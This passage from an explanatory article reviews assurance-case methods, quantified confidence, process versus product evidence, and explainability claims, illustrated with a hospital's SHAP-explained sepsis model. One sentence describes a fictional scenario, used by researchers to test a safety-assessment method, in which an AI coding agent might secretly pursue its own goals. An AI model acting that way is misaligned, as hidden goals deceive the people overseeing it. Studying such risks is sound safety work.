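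Some writers divide defeaters differently. In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby used only "rebutting" and "undercutting", with "undercutting" covering both insufficient evidence and a faulty connection to the claim.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) details Assurance 2.0's procedure for handling defeaters. A reviewer can begin with a doubt as vague as "I think there is something wrong here" and attach it to any part of the diagram. The claim above then counts as unsupported until someone investigates. If the investigation refutes the doubt, the argument stands, and its authors can keep the exchange as a note for later reviewers. If it confirms the doubt, they have to change the argument, and possibly the system.

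A confirmed defeater normally makes a claim unsupported rather than false. Suppose the hospital argues that doctors understand the alerts because they were trained, but a reviewer discovers that the training never took place. The doctors may understand the alerts anyway. Concluding that they do not would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent, which infers "not B" from "if A then B" and "not A".

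People writing an assurance case may also accept a confirmed defeater as a residual doubt if the risk is small enough. They have to keep count of these doubts because small ones can add up. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a static analysis tool that cannot settle certain questions about the code, so people must review them. Ten such questions may be acceptable, but a hundred would not be.

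The procedure does not find the defeaters, and authors who want their case to succeed are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information in favour of what one already believes. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) argues that a better process, in which authors look for ways the system may *not* be safe, will do more to address this than better notations and tools. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes involving outsiders whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the developer's reasoning.

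### A separate argument for confidence

A test report can look sound and still be unreliable. The testers may have chosen poor test cases, departed from the procedure or tested the wrong version, or someone may have corrupted the results before analysis. Addressing every such doubt within the safety argument soon makes the document very hard to follow.

Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, propose replacing the usual single argument with two linked ones, which together they call an assured safety argument. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and how it controls hazards. The confidence argument gives the reasons for trusting the safety argument. They object that writers of a single argument include anything that might bear on safety, often "just in case", and the important parts get lost.

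The two arguments meet at marked points in the diagram, called assurance claim points. Each marks something that the safety argument takes for granted:

- that a set of lower claims is enough to establish the claim above them;
- that background information, such as a list of hazards, is appropriate and trustworthy;
- that an item of evidence is enough to support the claim directly above it.

At each point, the confidence argument must persuade a sceptic that there are grounds for the assertion, that the case's authors have identified the remaining gaps in their knowledge, and that those gaps are too small to cause concern. Hawkins and colleagues call such a gap an assurance deficit. They value searching for deficits partly because a gap may hide evidence *against* the claim. For instance, if nobody has checked some code for infinite loops, one should ask how likely a check would be to find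 any.

In the hospital's original file, the link between "we ran SHAP" and "the system is explainable" would need an assurance claim point. The confidence argument there would fail because SHAP produces a chart whether or not the system is explainable, so the chart provides no grounds for confidence. In the repaired file, the hospital could offer some grounds and would have to list what it does not know, starting with the fact that nobody has watched a doctor use the scores. It should then ask what such an observation would probably show.

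Assurance 2.0 covers much of the same material in side-claims and written justifications within the main argument. Separating the safety and confidence arguments makes the first easier to read, but a busy reader can then skip the second. For the sepsis file, keeping the warrant in the main argument seems wiser, since almost all the doubt is about the warrant.

### Confidence by elimination

Eliminative argumentation starts from reasons for doubt. It derives from Francis Bacon's 1620 proposal to establish a scientific theory by refuting every reason it might be false. Weinstock, Goodenough and Klein turned this into an assurance method in which people writing an assurance case try to refute the claim that the system is unsafe.

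Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate it with an electrician who has just installed a light. To show that the light works, the electrician supposes that it is faulty and lists the possible causes: the bulb, the switch and the wiring. Any one of these would make the light faulty, so the electrician has to rule out all of them.

It is hard to know that the list is complete. In a longer version of the example, a reviewer objects that a light that works today might soon fail. The electrician can reply that the bulb is a long-lasting LED, but has no comparable answer for the switch and wiring. The example's conclusion is that future failure is a valid concern and that the case needs revising to deal with it.

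Weinstock, Goodenough and Klein express confidence as "x out of y", where y is the number of defeaters identified and x is the number eliminated. The warrant in the sepsis case has at least four defeaters, one for each point that a theory backing it would have to establish: the scores may be unfaithful, an input's share of the score may not explain the alert, doctors may misread the scores, and the scores may be reliable only under some conditions.

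Running SHAP eliminates none of these, so the hospital's score stays at 0 out of 4. A convincing faithfulness test might raise it to 1.

The score measures how many of the identified defeaters have been resolved, not the probability that the claim is true. A claim that scores zero out of four may still be true, but nobody has yet removed any of the reasons to doubt it. A score of three out of four does not mean a 75% probability, because the remaining doubt might be the one that matters. If a reviewer thinks of a fifth defeater, a score of four out of four becomes four out of five, although the model has not changed. That is reasonable for a measure of how well people have dealt with their doubts, but it also means that a cursory search for defeaters can produce a perfect score.

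The score also counts each defeater as either eliminated or not, with nothing in between. In the earlier illustration, unfaithful scores passed the faithfulness test 30% of the time, so someone still has to decide whether one pass is enough to eliminate the doubt about faithfulness.

### The dispute over numbers

Many researchers would like to go further and calculate the probability that the top claim is true. Engineers spend less on assuring equipment that poses less risk, and a number could help them decide where to economize. Words can also be misunderstood. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently. As a counterexample, they cite the *Challenger* disaster, in which managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious worries about the shuttle's seals in cold weather.

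*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), written for NASA, examined 12 methods. Five used Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how the probabilities of different statements depend on one another. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or its relatives, which distinguish disbelief in a claim from a lack of evidence about it. The last used weighted averages. Most of the proposals included a single worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce these examples, then looked for variations that gave implausible answers.

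Graydon and Holloway found counterexamples for nine of the 12 methods, although Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2024 that Graydon and Holloway had found them for all 12. In the original example for one method, confidence in a system's safety was 89.46%, based partly on 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut the 85% to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.40%. The method therefore still rated the system as probably safe even though the engineers had almost certainly missed a hazard.

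With other methods, many strong claims could mask a weak one. If 19 lower-level claims are well supported and the twentieth is not, an average will be high, even though the twentieth might concern a fatal hazard. Graydon and Holloway concluded that such methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service. A worked example cannot provide that validation, so they asked for controlled experiments or historical studies.

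Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) reply to these counterexamples one by one. Their main answer is that people should calculate confidence only after judging the argument logically sound. Nobody would accept a hazard list that was 99.99% likely to be incomplete, so the calculation would never begin. If someone did the calculation anyway, Bloomfield and Rushby's method would multiply 90% by 0.01% and get 0.009%, which is at least a sensible answer. The weak twentieth claim would also stop the calculation before it began.

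They also replaced their own earlier formulas. One multiplied together the confidence in all the lower claims, and the other added up the doubts (1 minus confidence) about them. Both gave very low confidence for large arguments and largely ignored the argument's structure. Deleting a whole branch would also raise the resulting confidence, so a hospital could have improved its score by removing the awkward claim about ward doctors.

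The new method chooses a formula according to why an argument has several lower claims. If two different kinds of evidence address the same worry, their doubts are multiplied. With 95% confidence from testing and 90% from static analysis, the remaining doubt is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%. If the lower claims cover separate hazards, the method takes a weighted average. If each one depends on the one before, it multiplies the confidences. The choice makes an enormous difference, as Bloomfield and Rushby show with three claims held at 90%, 85% and 80%:

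| How the three claims combine | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|
| Add up the doubts | 55% |
| Multiply the confidences, treating the claims as independent | 61.2% |
| Take a simple average | 85% |
| Use only the strongest claim | 90% |
| Multiply the doubts, treating them as independent | 99.7% |

Independence is particularly easy to assume and hard to establish. If two claims are each held with 49% confidence and the doubts about them are independent, the confidence that at least one is true is 74%. Bloomfield and Rushby note that without assuming independence, it could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

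Their reply deals with the counterexamples they discuss, but they also concede a good deal. People now have to decide whether an argument is good enough before they use the number, which only helps them compare arguments and find weak spots. The reply also relies on worked examples rather than the experiments or historical studies that Graydon and Holloway requested.

Barrett and colleagues discovered how demanding the arithmetic can be when they tried the two older formulas on a fragment of a safety case about AI and cyberattacks. The fragment needed seven probabilities: one for each of three claims given its evidence, one for the side-claim attached to each, and one for the side-claim that joined them together. To reach 95% confidence overall with seven equal probabilities p, multiplication requires:

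p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.993

Adding the doubts instead of multiplying the confidences gives almost the same answer. Either way, each of the seven components needs about 99.3% confidence, which Barrett and colleagues think would be extremely difficult to reach. The fragment is also only a small part of a much larger case. With 50 components, the same multiplication would require about 99.9% confidence in each.

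Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend those formulas for general use, but in their 2025 report they reconsider this fragment and find that multiplication is correct for its three main claims, since each step depends on the success of the one before. The new method also multiplies by confidence in the side-claims, so the 99.3% still holds. That figure does not apply to every argument. Barrett and colleagues note that several independent lines of support for one claim could make the target easier to reach.

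The sepsis warrant has a similar structure to their fragment. Doctors can learn from the scores why the model raised an alert only if the scores are faithful and the doctors read them correctly. If we were 90% confident that the scores are faithful and 80% confident that doctors would read them correctly if they are, we would be 72% confident that both conditions hold. This figure doesn't account for the warrant's other two defeaters.

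*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) tracks doubt without numbers by labelling each claim true, false or uncertain. Someone writing an assurance case needs strong knowledge to label a claim true or false. The evidence must consistently point in one direction, its interpretation must be uncontroversial, and its source and method must be trustworthy. Without such knowledge, the writer may assume a claim only if someone can enforce it or detect when it fails. If the justification for a step in the argument is uncertain or false, the claim it supports is uncertain, however good the evidence.

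Their example is a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs of structures. The developers want to claim that it is as good as an expert who inspects the structure up close. They have strong evidence that it finds cracks as often as experts do *when both look at the same photographs*. But nobody knows whether experts find more cracks in person than in photographs, so the top claim remains uncertain. The same reasoning applies to the hospital. Its log of 400 alerts may be impeccable, but the warrant is uncertain, and so is the claim that doctors can tell why the model raised an alert.

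Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested their method on real cases. They warn against converting its labels into probabilities, which could look more precise than the underlying knowledge allows. Practitioners seem to share this caution. In interviews with 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, the most common ways of gaining confidence were peer review, looking for defeaters and using checklists. The interviewees generally preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about numerical ones. They also said that formal methods, whether qualitative or numerical, added work and came with too little guidance.

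## Evidence about the process and evidence about the product

"We ran SHAP" is process evidence, which shows that someone carried out an activity or followed a method. Product evidence shows how the system behaves or is built, such as a count of the sepsis cases the model missed. Engineers of aircraft and industrial plant software have argued for decades about whether process evidence can support a claim about a product. They had a better reason to rely on it than the hospital does, because some of the properties they needed to establish are practically impossible to test.

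### One label, two jobs

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a plant when something goes wrong. Engineers who follow it list the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and decide how often the function that controls each hazard may fail. That limit places the function in one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that works continuously, SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 allows at most one per 100 million hours.

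For each SIL, the standard also marks software development techniques such as module testing, static analysis and formal proof as "recommended" or "highly recommended". Bishop (2005) points out in *SILs and Software* that a SIL therefore both sets a target for the behaviour of the safety function and identifies a set of development methods. Some developers take advantage of this by applying the techniques for a level and then claiming that the software's failure rate falls within that level's band.

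Civil aviation has a similar system. Its guidelines, DO-178C, sort software into Levels A to E according to how bad a failure would be, and Rushby counts 71 objectives for Level A, the most critical. The previous edition, DO-178B, had 66 objectives for Level A, 65 for Level B, 57 for Level C and 28 for Level D. The objectives cover activities such as reviewing requirements and tracing them to the code and tests. People outside the development team must carry out some of these activities.

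DO-178C does not make the mistake that Bishop describes. It states that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". Daniels and Tudor (2022) quote this passage with approval in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. But somebody still has to decide whether the aircraft is safe enough to fly, and the target corresponding to Level A software is one failure per billion flying hours.

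### Why the techniques don't establish the rate

*On Software Certification*, by Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford, starts with an example of a non-software product, a baby walker, which certifiers put through precisely defined tests with measurable outcomes. For software, certifiers mostly examine how the developers worked. *Certification and Assurance Cases*, a set of slides, lists as a fallacy an argument that results from this focus on process, that a company produces quality products because it conforms to ISO 9001, a quality management standard. The slides give a second version about IEC 62304, the process standard for medical-device software, which a supplier of sepsis models might well cite.

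Whether stricter processes produce safer software is partly an empirical question. John McDermid, a software-safety researcher at York, looked for evidence that risk varies with the levels in the standards. He concluded in 2001 that the evidence did not support the assumption that processes for higher levels lead to lower failure rates, though he acknowledged his assessment was not conclusive. Bishop finds "no technical basis" for linking the recommended techniques to the target rates.

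Bishop supports this with a calculation. Suppose that testers run a program for T hours and fix each fault as soon as it causes a failure. A fault that causes failures at a rate of φ per hour escapes the testing with probability e^(−φT), so it adds φe^(−φT) to the failure rate we should expect afterwards. Faults with a high φ usually show up during the tests, and those with a very low φ do little harm. The worst fault lies in between, at φ = 1/T, where it adds 1/(eT). For N remaining faults, the expected failure rate λ therefore has an upper limit:

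λ ≤ N / (eT)

He applied this to a real program of 200,000 lines, whose developers had followed a SIL 1-compliant process. They had found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and the trend suggested that one or two dangerous faults remained. For 1,060 hours of final testing, the formula gives a lower bound of 1,440 to 2,880 hours between dangerous failures. SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours, which is 35 to 70 times as long. The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure. This result is consistent with the bound, but 3,000 hours is far too short to demonstrate SIL 1. The system was still acceptable because other safeguards would limit the harm.

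The limit is a worst case, and Bishop thinks the true rate could be up to ten times better, which would still miss the target. His other point holds however cautious the formula is. The same techniques leave roughly the same number of faults per thousand lines, so a program of 10,000 lines would have about a twentieth as many faults as the larger one. With enough testing, the smaller program could meet SIL 1, even though it was developed by the same process.

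In *Software safety*, Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) describe a "large inductive gap" between a good process and a low failure rate. They trace it to a switch between two kinds of uncertainty. Hardware parts wear out at a rate that engineers can estimate from past parts. Software fails because of mistakes in its specification or design rather than wear, so a standard that requires a rigorous process offers confidence that there are few such mistakes. When a systems engineer asks whether the software achieves the required rate, the software engineer can only reply that the team followed the procedures for that level.

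Their remedy is to put an argument about the product between the process and the claim. In one example, two interlock components built in different ways guard against a missile launching prematurely. Tests and a mathematical analysis of each component provide the product evidence. Process evidence then supports the tests by showing that the testers were independent of the designers, and that the tests covered every defined safety requirement and ran on the final code and the real hardware.

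In the sepsis file, the record of which version, patients and settings an analyst used would support the SHAP scores in the same way. How much rigour the analyst needs depends on what the hospital wants to conclude from the scores. Hawkins and Kelly argue in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence* that people can judge whether evidence is sufficient only by considering how well it addresses a specific, explicit claim.

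### What nobody can test

The best defence of process evidence is that product evidence is sometimes out of reach. If a system fails at a constant rate λ, the probability that it survives T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than λ, engineers need a failure-free run long enough to bring this probability down to 5%, which takes about 3/λ hours. An annex to IEC 61508 that Daniels and Tudor reproduce gives the hours for each level. The last column converts them into years for a single machine:

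| Level | Dangerous failures allowed per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Years on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 3 million | 340 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 30 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 300 million | 34,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 3 billion | 340,000 |

Habli and colleagues cite a well-known estimate that testing for one failure in a billion hours would take 114,155 years, or a billion hours. They say tests before release can generally demonstrate one failure per 1,000 to 10,000 hours. Some important systems have targets that testing can demonstrate. According to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, the software-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear plant had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, and by the same reasoning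 about 3,000 successful simulated demands would be enough to support that.

Running many copies at once would shorten the wait, but Daniels and Tudor doubt that the hours would then be equivalent evidence. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run perfectly for 35,040 hours and fail the next day. A thousand copies running for 35 hours each would probably miss that date. The count also has to start again whenever the software changes, unless there is good reason to think the change doesn't matter. A hospital that retrains its sepsis model every few months would face the same problem.

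Process evidence is also appropriate when the claim is about a process. UNECE R155, a United Nations regulation on vehicle cybersecurity, requires manufacturers to have a working system for managing security risks. Regulators sometimes watch a penetration test, in which someone attacks a vehicle's software. *Goal-Based Regulation*, written by a consultant at the security company NCC Group, argues that watching the test is less valuable than seeing how the manufacturer chose its scope, sorted the findings and made repairs. Records of those activities are direct evidence of a working system. A hospital could similarly use its meeting minutes to show that it reviews the model's errors every month, although the minutes would not show that the errors are rare.

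### What supports the inference in aviation

The other defence of process evidence is that airliner software has a good safety record. That record still held in 2022, nearly 30 years after DO-178B was published, with about 27,000 commercial jets in service. Daniels and Tudor conclude that meeting the objectives has been sufficient for certifying software.

Rushby offers an explanation of how the inference works. Let p be the probability that the software has no faults at all, and let q be the probability that faulty software fails on any one flight. Then:

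P(no failure in n flights) = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

Only the second term shrinks as flights accumulate. With invented values of p = 0.95 and q = 1 in 10,000, the probability of no failure is 99.5% over 1,000 flights and 96.8% over 10,000, and it never drops below 95%. A good process can therefore support a prediction about hundreds of millions of flights by making it likely that the software is free of faults, without anyone measuring a tiny failure rate.

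Certifiers also need reassurance in case the software has faults, and failure-free flights provide it. Rushby calculates that when p is above 0.9, the prediction for n flights stays well above p if the aircraft has already completed more than about n/10 flights without failure. A thousand test flights would therefore cover roughly the first 10,000 in service. By then there are more failure-free flights to draw on, so confidence can grow as the fleet grows.

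So the inference in aviation depends on a judgement about the process and on a large and growing body of product evidence. But that record supports the objectives only as a package, and Rushby admits that we don't really know why current practices are effective. The record also covers only whether software did what its requirements specified. In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019, the software was correctly implementing its requirements when it pushed the nose down after a sensor failed.

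Very little of this carries over to the sepsis model. A flight-control program might be free of faults, but a model that predicts sepsis from vital signs will certainly miss some patients. If "fault" includes a missed case, p is zero and the formula reduces to (1 − q)ⁿ, so somebody has to measure q. This is fairly easy because the model makes mistakes often enough for a hospital to count them. The claim about explanations can also be tested, in a trial with ward doctors that would take days or weeks rather than 114,155 years.

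A track record for SHAP comparable to aviation's would need to cover many systems on which people had run SHAP, and show how often users could then tell why the system had produced its output. The number of people who use SHAP doesn't show this. Such a record would also be harder to compile than aviation's. Investigators look into every airliner crash, but a doctor who misunderstands an alert may still treat the patient correctly, so nobody will notice the mistake.

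Test records for self-driving cars can be misleading evidence. Developers in California report how often a human had to take over, and some boast of thousands of miles between interventions. NCC Group's consultant objects that this figure depends on how aggressively a company tests and what it counts as a safety-critical handover.

### When a tool replaces a check

Engineers qualify a tool by showing that it is fit for a particular use in a project. DO-330, one of the documents that accompany DO-178C, covers this process. A tool needs qualification when a team uses it to eliminate, reduce or automate a required activity and nobody verifies its output. A compiler often doesn't need it because engineers test the compiled program. A program that measures test coverage usually does, since engineers rely on its report instead of working out the coverage by hand.

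DO-330 has five levels of qualification. The strictest applies to tools that could introduce an error into the most critical software, and less strict levels apply to tools that could only fail to detect an error. Qualification covers a stated use, so a team that changes the tool's version or settings may have to repeat some of the qualification work.

Under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for the electronics in road vehicles, a team assesses whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error or fail to reveal one, and how likely another step is to catch the problem. If the risk is low, the tool needs no qualification. Otherwise, the team can point to previous use of the tool, assess how its makers developed it, test it against its requirements, or choose one whose makers followed a safety standard. Two of these options rely on process evidence, so the problem of connecting a process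 to a product can recur for the tool itself.

Whether an explanation library such as SHAP needs qualification would also depend on how it is used. If a data scientist ran it to decide which inputs to investigate first, a misleading score would waste an afternoon, and the investigation would probably expose the error. But suppose the team had planned to remove the record of blood-culture orders and see how the alerts changed, then skipped the experiment because SHAP gave that input a low score. SHAP would have replaced a check, and if the score was wrong, a model whose alerts merely repeat doctors' suspicions could reach the wards.

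To qualify SHAP for that use, the hospital would first have to write down what the tool must get right. For example, SHAP's top five inputs might have to include any input whose removal changes more than 5% of alerts. The team could test this on models built to depend on known inputs, using similar patient data and the same library version and settings.

Qualifying a SHAP library would probably be harder than qualifying a coverage tool. Whether a test exercised a line of code has a definite answer, and a coverage tool only has to report it correctly. A SHAP library can calculate its scores exactly as designed and still fail the hospital's requirement, because the scores may not measure what the hospital needs to know. If the scores appear on a ward display, the doctors who read them are also part of the process, so qualifying the library would cover only part of it.

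### When the safety case is the tool

Producing a safety case can itself stand in for showing that a system is safe. Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 when fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. According to the official inquiry, as excerpted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, and was "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

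Haddon-Cave's speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) adds details to his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The aircraft's manufacturers wrote the safety case. Nobody who flew or maintained Nimrods at their base contributed to it, and very few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed XV230. The safety case also did not address the lack of fire suppression in the compartment where fuel and hot pipes were close together.

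Haddon-Cave calls the result "paper safety". The existence of a completed safety case stood in for the aircraft's safety, much as running SHAP stands in for explainability in the hospital's file. Audits did little to correct this because they tended to examine how safety cases were produced rather than their substance. He notes that a former railway inspector had already made the same complaint to an inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

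He still considers safety cases invaluable when used properly. His recommendations included keeping them short, writing them in-house with the people who operate the equipment, and renaming them "risk cases" so that authors would focus on managing risk instead of assuming safety.

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, takes a more critical view. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she reserves the term "safety case" for an argument for why a system is safe, and she worries that such arguments lead to confirmation bias. Andrew Rae summarized her concern in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. In his summary, regulators who read a case for safety slip into the mindset of the people presenting it, when they should be acting as adversaries. Haddon-Cave made a very similar complaint, that military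 safety cases had become self-fulfilling prophecies.

In the same discussion, Peter Ladkin asked why, if the bias is such a big problem, it doesn't badly affect the engineers who approve aircraft designs on behalf of the US aviation regulator. One possible answer is that aviation guidelines fix most of the required evidence in advance, which leaves an applicant less room to choose favourable material than under a safety-case regime, where the applicant selects both the evidence and the argument. This is speculation, and neither side offered a study of how reviewers behave.

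Accident statistics don't settle the matter either. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* cites Leveson's claim that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". Rushby reports that British offshore accidents fell steeply after safety cases were introduced. Both can be true, because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous however it is regulated.

### Does anyone understand the case?

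People once had to learn how a system worked and what could go wrong with it to write a good safety case, so the document was also evidence of their understanding. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that this may no longer hold. Developers are under pressure to release systems quickly, which leaves less time for scrutiny, and AI can now generate a coherent safety case that nobody involved really understands.

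They propose assessing the understanding separately, in two documents. The first, called an Understanding Basis, has to show that:

- the safety argument is logically sound and hangs together;
- facts and evidence support it;
- its simplifications are "true enough" for the decision;
- it agrees with outside sources, or explains why it doesn't.

The third requirement draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who calls useful simplifications "felicitous falsehoods". SHAP scores on a ward display might qualify, but the hospital would have to argue that the scores are accurate enough for a doctor deciding whether to act on an alert.

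The second document is a Personal Understanding Statement, a small assurance case whose top claim is that the decision-maker understands enough to make the decision. They have to understand the system in its setting, the safety argument, the decision itself and why it was framed that way. For each of these, they should be able to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. They also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

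Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two examples. One was a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent that might secretly pursue its own goals. The other was the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the dangers of superhuman AI. They completed both analyses, and doing so led them to change the fictional system's design and the argument for its safety. They also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet given them to anyone, so it is unknown whether the tests can distinguish someone who understands a system from someone who has only read the file.

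An AI could also write a Personal Understanding Statement, which would make it another document standing in for the property it describes. Answers to live questions are harder to fake. For example, before the hospital's medical director approves the sepsis model, a reviewer could ask what would happen to the alerts if the laboratory's lactate results began arriving two hours late.

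## What it means to claim that a system is explainable

The hospital made "the system is explainable" precise by restating it as "when the model raises an alert, a ward doctor can tell why". It could instead have meant that patients can find out why a doctor gave them antibiotics, that a data scientist can trace the cause of forty false alarms in one day, or that an inspector can see whether the model treats old and young patients alike. The same SHAP chart could help with one of these and be useless for the others.

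Until the hospital chooses, two people could agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about whether it is explainable. *Position* (2026), a paper urging explainability researchers to put foundations before new methods, includes a checklist for assessing whether any experiment could refute a claim. No experiment could refute "the system is explainable". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton similarly concluded that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas, since people wanted it for different and sometimes conflicting reasons.

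### Making the claim testable

Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, guidance for the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, asks what needs explaining, when, to whom and for what reason. A testable claim also needs a standard of success. For the sepsis model, the hospital might choose as follows:

| What to specify | Some of the options | The hospital's choice |
|---|---|---|
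| Audience | Patient, doctor, data scientist, regulator | A ward doctor with an hour's training on the display |
| Object | One alert, the whole model, the way developers built it | One alert |
| Purpose | Acting on a prediction, contesting it, finding faults | Deciding whether to examine the patient at once |
| Time | Before installation, during use, after an accident | Within a minute of the alert |
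| Standard of success | Satisfied users, correct answers, better decisions | The doctor names the main reason for at least 90 of 100 alerts |

Describing the audience only as "doctors" would be too vague. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) recommends stating the type and level of background knowledge an explanation requires, and distinguishes knowledge of machine learning from knowledge of the subject. A doctor knows what high lactate means but may not know that SHAP scores are relative to a baseline, while a data scientist may know only about the baseline. The paper also advises telling users when an explanation isn't causal, as most aren't, so that they don't draw the wrong conclusions.

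The purpose of an explanation affects which method is suitable. Chen and Storchan (2021), in *Seven challenges for harmonizing explainability requirements*, a short review from JPMorgan's AI research group, distinguish two statements about a loan applicant: that the lender will refuse her if her income is too low, and that she *would* get the loan if she earned more. They write that SHAP provides evidence only for statements of the first kind, and that the second kind calls for methods for finding what would change the result. A doctor who asks whether a normal repeat lactate result would cancel the alert is asking a question of the second kind.

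The standard of success is the hardest part to write. Ward's *Interpretability evaluation* describes three ways to test explanations. The most demanding gives the real product to its real users, as when radiologists try out software that marks fractures on X-rays. Of the three, only this test would give the hospital much evidence about its ward doctors. A less demanding test asks laypeople to do something simpler, such as picking the better of two explanations. The least demanding involves no people: if earlier studies found that users understand decision trees, developers can count how many levels a new tree has.

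A trial with doctors also needs a correct answer for each alert, and that answer can't come from SHAP. If the examiners marked doctors against the SHAP scores, a doctor who read the chart accurately would get full marks even when the chart was wrong about the model. The examiners could instead change one input at a time and record which change lowers the model's score most. This is only one way to define the main reason for an alert, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes many definitions of faithfulness in the literature that are not equivalent. Chen and Storchan add that the usual measure covers every possible input, so it gives too much weight to combinations that never occur, such as those describing patients who could not exist.

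The hospital therefore has to state in the claim which test it chose. It could write, "For at least 90 of 100 alerts, ward doctors given a minute with the display can name the input whose change would lower the score most." If the doctors could do this for only 70 alerts, that would refute the claim.

### Five words that people confuse

In *Interpretability techniques*, Ward calls a model *transparent* if we understand how it works and *explainable* if we understand why it makes its decisions. *Interpretability* covers both. The nurse's paper chart is transparent because anyone can follow the addition. The sepsis model is not transparent, so the hospital relies on SHAP, a "post-hoc" method, which means it analyses a model after training.

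Transparency can also apply to different things, such as the training algorithm or the model it produces. The hospital's data scientists might understand every step of the algorithm without understanding the model.

Other sources define interpretability, explainability and transparency differently. Ward quotes a definition of interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Medical regulators call almost the same thing explainability. The EU's AI Act calls a system "transparent" if people can interpret its output, although in Ward's terms a system could meet that description by being explainable. An assurance case that uses any of these words needs to define it.

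*Faithfulness* and *plausibility* describe an explanation rather than a model. A faithful explanation matches what the model computes, and a plausible one seems convincing to a person. Ward recommends testing separately whether explanations satisfy their audience and whether they are faithful, because an explanation can have one quality without the other.

### Convincing but wrong

Suppose the model raises an alert mainly because a doctor has ordered a blood culture, but the display attributes the alert to high lactate and low blood pressure. The patient has both, so when the doctor on duty compares the display with the patient's notes, they agree, and the doctor reports that the explanation makes sense. The explanation is highly plausible but wrong about the model, so the claim that the doctor can tell why the model raised the alert is false. Checking the notes can't reveal the error because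 they don't record what the model based its alert on.

The doctor may now think the model has found independent signs of sepsis, when it has mostly repeated a colleague's suspicion. *Navigating Disagreement* warns about this kind of use, in which a clinician relies on an explanation to judge whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. Asking more experienced doctors may not help. Chen and Storchan cite research suggesting that people generally over-trust AI explanations, whatever their expertise.

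A faithful display would have put the blood-culture order at the top, and doctors might well have found that odd. If the hospital chose between two explanation methods by asking doctors which was more convincing, it could easily pick the unfaithful one. Plausibility would be good evidence of faithfulness if the hospital already knew that the model reasoned as doctors do, but finding out whether it does is one reason the hospital wants explanations.

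### Exact but unreadable

Now suppose the hospital gives its doctors a printout of the model's two million parameters and the arithmetic that connects them. The printout is faithful because it is the model, but no doctor could learn from it why the model raised an alert. A developer could use it to recalculate any score and see how the score responds to changes. The printout makes the model no more explainable to the doctors, although the developer may now be able to explain it.

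A large decision tree is a less clear-cut case. It sorts patients with a series of yes-or-no questions, and nobody can take in a whole tree with 4,000 endpoints. People can still easily understand an alert that follows from four answers, though not one that follows from sixty. Ward reports that a survey of the field treats transparency as a property of whole models, so a model cannot be transparent for only some of its decisions. That seems too strict when the claim is about individual alerts.

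Most practical explanations fall between the misleading display and the printout. *The Explainability Trilemma*, another article in The Burden of Proof, reports a proof that any explanation simpler than its model must disagree with it on some inputs. The hospital needs to know how often the explanation and the model disagree on the patients in its wards.

### What different people need

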